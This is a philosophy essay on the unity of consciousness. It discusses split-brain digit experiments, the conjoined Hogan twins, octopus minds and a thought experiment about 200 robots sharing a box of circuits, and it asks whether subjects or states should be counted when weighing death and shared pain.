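Marcel (1994), in *What is Relevant to the Unity of Consciousness?*, doubts that the patients were conscious of both digits. Two of them could not point to or draw the left-hand digit, and the third could do so only after two to five seconds, whereas every answer in the experiment took less than two seconds. The patients answered without hesitating, but researchers had been testing them for about 25 years, and people with that much practice often guess without complaint. Sergent told Marcel by telephone, "I doubt very much that they were simultaneously conscious of both fields."

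Even if both digits were conscious, the patients might have treated them as shapes in one task and as quantities in the other. They also did the tasks at different times. Marcel wishes Sergent had asked patients whether the two digits were the same after each judgment about which was higher. Hurley proposes a similar test, in which patients would press a button for the higher digit and say aloud whether the digits matched.

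A more damaging problem is that the effect may not exist. Marcel reports that Seymour, Reuter-Lorenz and Gazzaniga tested two patients whose connecting fibres had been completely cut, and both performed at chance on both tasks. The researchers also realised that somebody who sees only one digit can often guess correctly which is higher, by guessing that the other digit is higher if they see 4 or less, guessing that it is lower if they see 6 or more, and picking at random if they see 5.

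Suppose the digits run from 1 to 9 and every pair of different digits is equally likely. With this strategy, you are right eight times out of eight if you see a 1 or a 9, seven if you see a 2 or an 8, six for a 3 or a 7, five for a 4 or a 6, and four on average for a 5. That makes 56 correct answers out of 72, or about 78%. Three split-brain patients scored around 80% when the researchers told them to use the strategy, and their scores fell to chance when the researchers chose digits that made it useless.

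The strategy explains Sergent's main finding well, because seeing one digit helps you guess which is higher but not whether the two are the same. It explains the judgments of equality in the third experiment less well. Sergent's patients could also have moved their eyes during the 150 milliseconds the digits were visible, but that should have helped them on every task. The results are weak evidence for partial unity, because they come from only a handful of patients and an attempt to replicate them failed.

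Marcel thinks his own work with ordinary people is more relevant. On each trial, ten volunteers watched for a very faint light and used a blink, a button press and speech to report whether they had seen it. In the first blocks of trials, they blinked "yes" on 65% of the trials with a light and 37.5% of those without. Their spoken reports were less accurate, at 55% and 42.5%. Sometimes a person reported a light with the button but said they hadn't seen one, and they didn't notice the contradiction unless they could answer at leisure. When Marcel asked them to guess instead of reporting what they saw, they were more accurate, and the three kinds of response differed much less.

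Marcel concludes that different ways of reporting can have different access to the same experience. He describes two acts of awareness that are each unified with one experience but not with each other. This is the same structure as A, B and the bell, but in one ordinary person. However, the relation he describes is access, so his results don't show that the experience itself is only partly unified. When one act of awareness doesn't include the light at all, Marcel considers this a split in consciousness, not partial unity.

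There is better evidence that the halves of a divided brain still share something. Hurley cites Colwyn Trevarthen's report of a patient who stared at a central point while trying to respond with the left hand to an object on the right. The object seemed to vanish the moment the hand began to move. Trevarthen argued that surgery can't completely duplicate a person's consciousness, because both halves remain connected to the same brain stem. If he is right, the brain stem is something like the robots' box, though we don't know how much of these patients' experience depends on it.

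Salisbury notes that different operations leave the halves of the brain connected to different degrees. She considers partial unity a serious possibility for these patients and thinks they do not always have a determinate number of minds. It may be useful to count the same patient as two for some purposes and as one for others.

### Twins with a bridge between their brains

Krista and Tatiana Hogan are twins joined at the head. A bridge of tissue links their thalami, the structures that pass most sensory signals to the brain's outer layers. According to Schwitzgebel and Nelson, the twins have different personalities but can report each other's sensory experiences. If Krista can report what Tatiana sees, there are at least three possible explanations. The twins might share one token experience, as A and B do under Sharing. A signal might cross the bridge and produce a separate experience in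 each twin. Or Krista might receive information about what Tatiana sees without having the experience herself.

Salisbury uses the twins to ask whether two people can share a sensation and, if so, whether there would be one token experience or two. Schwitzgebel and Nelson cite Cochrane among those who discuss the view that distinct subjects can have the very same experience. They also ask whether every possible pair of twins joined at the head must contain determinately one subject or determinately two. Integrated information theory would require a definite whole number of subjects. On that theory, if Krista and Tatiana are two subjects, the bridge can belong to at most one of them.

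The twins are more like the two aliens who share the sound of a motor than like the 200 robots. Each twin has most of a brain to herself, and their different personalities are a good reason to count them as two people. They seem to share sensory input, whereas the robots also share their thinking, which makes it much harder to say whether the robots are one mind or many.

### How far the evidence reaches

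Gottlieb and Fischer distinguish two strategies for counting the subjects in an animal. One, the duplication strategy, is based on Schechter's work on split-brain patients. Some people who have had one half of the upper brain surgically removed or disconnected are conscious. A split-brain patient contains two similar systems, each with one half of the upper brain, so each should be enough for experience. The two systems overlap because both include the rest of the body.

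Two sources of experience don't imply two subjects, because the halves might interact so closely that they support only one. The strategy therefore relies on two further premises, that experiences have the same subject if and only if they are phenomenally unified, and that phenomenal unity and access unity always go together. Gottlieb and Fischer call the second premise contentious.

On the mind-first strategy, we count minds before asking whether they are conscious. We might look for systems that can work independently, or for mental states that affect one another directly instead of through behaviour and perception. Gottlieb and Fischer recommend this approach for octopuses, whose arms contain about 350 million of their 500 million neurons. We can't use duplication there, because we know of nothing like an octopus arm that is definitely conscious. An amputated arm can still reach and grasp,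 but this doesn't show that an attached arm has its own mind. In one study, octopuses used their eyes to guide a single arm through a maze, which suggests that the arm and the central brain work together.

Before the flip, the duplication strategy gives two subjects for A and B. The box with A's circuits would be conscious if B had never existed, and likewise for the box with B's. Neither robot can use the circle and the square together in speech or reasoning, so the two experiences belong to different subjects. Under integrated information theory, this argument fails at its first step, because exclusion means that a part that would be conscious alone can lose that consciousness when it belongs to a larger complex.

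After the flip, the robots can use every pair of contents together, because the bell, the warmth and the street are all available to both. Taken at face value, the strategy's principles then imply that there is one subject. But the test compares contents, so it can't distinguish a collapse into one subject from 200 subjects with exactly similar experiences. The mind-first strategy has trouble even before the flip, because the box interacts directly with every robot's circuits, while those circuits affect one another only through the box. If interaction through the box counts as direct, there was already one mind. If it doesn't, each robot's circuits share a mind with the box but not with the other robots' circuits.

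The human cases also involve differences in brain connections, whereas the prankster leaves the links between box and bodies alone and removes the experiences that differ. Surgeons cut connections between brain regions, and the Hogan twins were born with a connection that other people lack. The closest human equivalent to the prankster's change would be to show both halves of a split-brain patient's brain the same thing, as Sergent did with matching digits. Her patients could often judge such digits equal, though they did no better than chance when asked whether the digits were the same or different. The rest of what each half was processing presumably still differed. If an experimenter could make everything else match too, the patient would give the same answers whether there was one subject or two.

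## What the count decides about harm and death

Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023) ask how many people die if somebody destroys Aleph and its 200 robots, and who makes a promise that comes from the mouth of one robot, A3. They also ask whether, if A3 throws herself into a volcano on Aleph's instructions, one person has committed suicide at another's command or a single person has given up something like a limb. They think the answers plausibly depend on how many minds there are, because in beings as sophisticated as we are, the number of persons generally equals the number of minds.

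Schwitzgebel and Nelson later use "subject" in a narrower sense, which weakens this link, though they add that the subject who has your present experiences is "certainly not someone other than you". The number of subjects might therefore be relevant to how many people die, but not settle it.

The box case shows that a subject can end with little lost. Suppose a plan forms in the box and A's body walks into the volcano, while the box and the other 199 bodies carry on. Under Sharing, the bundle rule implies that one subject has ended, because nobody now has the circle together with the box experiences. But only a body and a faint circle are gone. This is much closer to losing a limb than to a suicide, because almost everything else A felt is still there, and so is the machinery that did most of A's thinking.

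Suppose A promises to water the flowers tomorrow. If the decision was made in the box, all 200 subjects had the same experience of deciding, and A only said the promise aloud, so B could hardly disown it. In his 2022 talk *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*, Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, argues that connected minds can make up a shared agent with obligations of its own, but that they still have duties to one another as long as their beliefs and values differ. The robots in the box case have almost nothing to differ about. The flip doesn't obviously cancel the promise either. In 1971, Parfit proposed describing promises and intentions without assuming that the person who makes them is the person who carries them out. On such a description, whoever is left after the flip could inherit the promise, whether or not it is the same subject.

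### Does the prankster kill anyone?

If each lost subject is a death, the prankster kills 199 subjects by turning the shapes off and creates 199 by turning them on again. Doing both ten times would cause 1,990 deaths, yet nobody would treat it as an emergency.

The problem gets worse if a saboteur plans to destroy the box. If he destroys it while the shapes are on, he ends 200 subjects. If he switches the shapes off a second before destroying it, he ends only one. It would be absurd to say that he saved 199 lives by removing some faint shapes first. So anyone who counts 200 deaths in the first case seems to have to count 199 deaths in the second when the shapes go off. It is more plausible that destroying the box, even with the shapes on, is not as bad as killing 200 ordinary people.

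Nobody notices the flip, but that doesn't show that nobody dies, since a person who dies in deep sleep notices nothing either. If an exact duplicate took someone's place overnight, friends wouldn't notice, and many people would still say that somebody had died. But in that case a whole brain has stopped working, while the prankster stops only the circuits behind the faint shapes. Under Sharing, the same experiences of the bell, the warmth and the street continue. Someone could still insist that 199 souls have vanished, but they would have to explain what those souls lost that was worth having.

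Parfit considers what people would lose by fusing. In his example, someone who likes Palladio and plans to visit Venice fuses with someone who likes Giotto and plans to visit Padua. The resulting person can have both tastes and both plans. If their traits conflict, as when one hates red hair and votes Labour while the other loves red hair and votes Conservative, the result is a floating voter who is indifferent to red hair. Parfit says that "only the very self-satisfied" would regard such changes as death, since many people welcome treatments that alter their character and desires. He concludes that fusion is neither clearly survival nor clearly a failure to survive, and that what matters in survival comes in degrees.

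What Parfit calls psychological connectedness comes in degrees. It consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an intention, and the flip leaves nearly all of them in place.

The flip is sudden, but it breaks hardly any psychological connections, so its speed gives little reason to worry on Zohny and Savulescu's (2024) account. In *When Two Become One*, they consider people who merge their minds through devices that link their brains. They suggest that a rapid and radical merger could be "a kind of death of an existing psychological identity", whereas both identities might persist through a gradual one. Speed matters on their account because a sudden merger can break psychological connections.

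Under Sharing, the prankster probably kills nobody in the sense that makes death a serious loss. If there is no collapse, all the subjects survive. A serious loss is harder to rule out under Similarity with collapse, because 199 copies of every box experience end. If the robots would have enjoyed many more years, most of that enjoyment never occurs, although no robot misses out on any of it. Whether that is a loss depends on how we should add up experiences, and the same question arises for pain.

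### Counting sufferers and counting pains

Sebo asks how to count a single unit of pleasure that two minds share. We could count it once, because there is only one pleasure, or twice, because two minds benefit from it. He leans towards counting it once.

The talk came out of a joint project with Luke Roelofs. Roelofs and Sebo call the two methods state-counting and subject-counting. State-counting adds up the good and bad states, counting each token state once however many subjects have it. Subject-counting counts it once for each subject who has it. The methods can give different totals only if subjects can share a token state, and most people assume that every pain belongs to exactly one subject.

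Suppose the box produces a pain whose badness for one subject is 10, and every robot feels it. The table shows the total badness before and after the flip.

| Branch | Subject-counting | State-counting |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing with collapse | 2,000, then 10 | 10, then 10 |
| Sharing without collapse | 2,000, then 2,000 | 10, then 10 |
| Similarity with collapse | 2,000, then 10 | 2,000, then 10 |
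| Similarity without collapse | 2,000, then 2,000 | 2,000, then 2,000 |

Under Sharing with collapse, subject-counting has strange implications. Suppose a doctor can either give the box a drug that halves the pain or flip the switch. The drug would lower the total to 1,000 and make every robot feel better, while the switch would lower it to 10 but leave every robot hurting as much as before. Subject-counting implies that the switch is better than any drug that removes less than 99.5% of the pain. It also implies that the designers of a happy box could turn a pleasure worth 10 into one worth 2,000 just by adding 200 faint shapes.

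State-counting avoids both results, since the box contains one pain or pleasure throughout. Under Similarity, however, state-counting makes no difference, because the box contains 200 pains before the flip.

### A shared hand and a shared head

Subject-counting looks much better when two people share very little. In an example from Roelofs and Sebo, you and a friend share the sensations of your left hand and nothing else. Hitting that hand with a hammer causes one token pain but puts two people in agony, which seems about as bad as hitting two unconnected people.

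Counting a shared pain once could also be unfair. Suppose you and your friend share a pain of badness 10, and two strangers each have a separate pain of badness 6. If there is only enough medicine for one pair, state-counting favours the strangers by 12 to 10. Subject-counting favours you and your friend by 20 to 12, which seems right.

When subjects share nearly everything, however, counting them separately seems wrong. If larger people contain more overlapping subjects, as in Simon's objection, subject-counting implies that hitting a larger person's hand is worse even if it hurts no more, but few people would accept that.

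The philosopher Javier-Castellanos gives another example. Manuel and Jimena have equally painful migraines, and you have one spare painkiller. Manuel will later divide into two people. On Lewis's view of division, two people already share Manuel's body, so subject-counting implies that Manuel should get the pill. But his future division seems to give you no reason to prefer him. State-counting explains why, if the two people in his body share a single migraine.

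Another case from Roelofs and Sebo is closer to the prankster's switch. Two patients each need a very painful procedure, and doctors can fuse their minds so that they share one stream of consciousness until it is over. This might be an improvement, because there would be one pain instead of two. Or it might change nothing, because two people would still go through it. Roelofs and Sebo leave the case open. Under Sharing, the robots, unlike the patients, had a single pain all along, so the flip doesn't reduce the number of pains.

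### What makes a pain bad

Roelofs and Sebo try to respect both sets of intuitions. They accept state-counting, but argue that much of what makes a state good or bad is its contribution to a wider experience. If two people share a sensation but little else, most of its badness may lie in states they do not share.

They use taste as their model. Krista Hogan likes ketchup, but her conjoined twin Tatiana doesn't, and Tatiana once tried to scrape the taste off her own tongue while Krista was eating it. Suppose the twins share one token taste. It is part of a pleasant experience for Krista and an unpleasant one for Tatiana, so we have little inclination to call the taste itself good or bad. Its value comes from how each girl's mind responds to it.

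We can treat the hammer blow similarly. You and your friend share the sensation, but each of you has your own fear of another blow, wish for the pain to stop, and worries about how an injured hand will affect your work. On a strong version of this view, the sensation isn't bad in itself, and all the badness lies in these unshared states. On a weaker version, the sensation is somewhat bad in itself, and the unshared states make it worse.

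We can put this into numbers. Let *s* be the badness that lies in what the subjects share, and *u* the badness that lies in what each subject has alone. For *N* subjects, the total is

*s* + *Nu*.

If the blow has a badness of 10 for each of you, with 2 from the shared sensation and 8 from your own reaction, the total is 2 + (2 × 8) = 18, because the sensation is counted once. That is close to the 20 you get by counting subjects. If the sensation has no badness of its own, all 10 comes from each person's reaction, and the total is exactly 20.

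The robots' fear, wish for relief and worry about tomorrow all arise in the box, so they are shared too. Sebo allows in the talk that a shared pleasure might set off further pleasures in each mind, as when both people think how wonderful it is. But if the robots think this, they have one thought between them. Only the faint shapes are private. Even if a millionth of the badness somehow lay in each robot's shape, *u* would be 0.00001, and the total would be about 10.002 before the flip and just under 10 after it, so the switch would have almost no effect on the amount of suffering.

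This depends on how wide the "wider experience" is. If unpleasantness belongs to a robot's total field of experience, there are 200 unpleasant total fields before the flip, because each contains a different shape. Counting each one once gives 2,000 again. The same happens on the one-experience view, since the pain then can't be counted as a state the robots share. To get a total near 10, Roelofs and Sebo need the bad state to include the robots' reactions to the pain but not an irrelevant circle. That seems reasonable, but it means that some parts of a field can't help determine the value of what is in it.

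The general idea has some support from ordinary life. People seek out frightening films, and some find that suffering makes a hard climb feel more worthwhile, so a normally unpleasant experience can contribute to a pleasant one. Roelofs and Sebo can also allow that a specialised brain system produces pain as a sensation, since their claim is about pain's unpleasantness. If a similarly isolated system also produced the unpleasantness, that would threaten their reconciliation, because most of the badness of the pain in the shared hand would then be in the shared state, and state-counting would again give a total near 10.

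### Pain with nobody in it

Javier-Castellanos objects that pains are bad only because they are bad for the beings who have them, so state-counting makes a fetish of pain by caring about how many pains there are and not how many beings are in pain. Applied to the robots, the objection is that 200 subjects are hurting before the flip, and that having only one pain among them doesn't make it less bad for any of them.

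Roelofs and Sebo have a good reply when the overlap is slight. They hold that the blow to the shared hand is bad largely because of its effect on each person's whole life, so their view already takes the people into account. When the overlap is complete, they argue that the subjects share everything that makes them matter as individuals, including their values, their intentions and their capacity to reflect. It might therefore be a fetish to count them separately just because they are technically distinct.

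This reply suits the robots fairly well. If the box produces the thought "make it stop", there is one plea, however many subjects have it, and granting it for one grants it for all. Someone who thinks that things can only be bad by being bad for somebody can accept this too, by holding that the pain is bad for each of the 200 but that these harms don't add up. But the reply needs an explanation of why they don't, since the sufferings of two hundred strangers would add up even if they all wanted exactly the same thing. Unlike the strangers, the robots share a single token wish and a single token pain, so the reply works only if the number of subjects does not in itself make things worse.

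### Does state-counting make the collapse harmless?

Under Sharing, most of what seemed alarming about the collapse disappears if we count states. The total badness stays at about 10 after the flip, and the only future happiness lost is whatever the faint shapes would have contributed. But this doesn't prove that losing 199 subjects is harmless, because state-counting assumes that an extra subject for the same pain makes nothing worse. Anyone disturbed by the collapse is likely to reject that assumption.

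The cases of near-total overlap support state-counting less than they first seem to. Most people don't think that Manuel's migraine counts double. This could be because a second subject with the same pain adds no badness, or because there is no second subject in Manuel's body. Only the first explanation supports state-counting. To decide between the two explanations, we would need a case with clearly many subjects who clearly share almost everything. The 200 robots are meant to be such a case, but people who doubt that there are 2,000 units of badness may also doubt that there are 200 subjects, as Schwitzgebel and Nelson do.

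A discrete phenomenal realist who insists on all 200 subjects has the most to gain from state-counting. It lets the realist accept a collapse without treating the prankster as a mass killer. It also weakens the objection that such a small change can't alter such an important fact, because the number of subjects no longer matters much morally. The realist can still say that the number is a deep fact about the world. Many deep facts have no moral importance, but it is surprising that the number of conscious subjects would be one of them.

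None of this helps under Similarity, and uncertainty between the two views could matter a lot in practice. Suppose an engineer is sure that the flip would leave one subject with one pain, but thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the robots have separate copies beforehand. By state-counting, the expected badness is (0.1 × 2,000) + (0.9 × 10) = 209 before the flip and 10 afterward. If the engineer can't stop the pain, flipping the switch is worth considerable effort, even though no robot will report feeling better.
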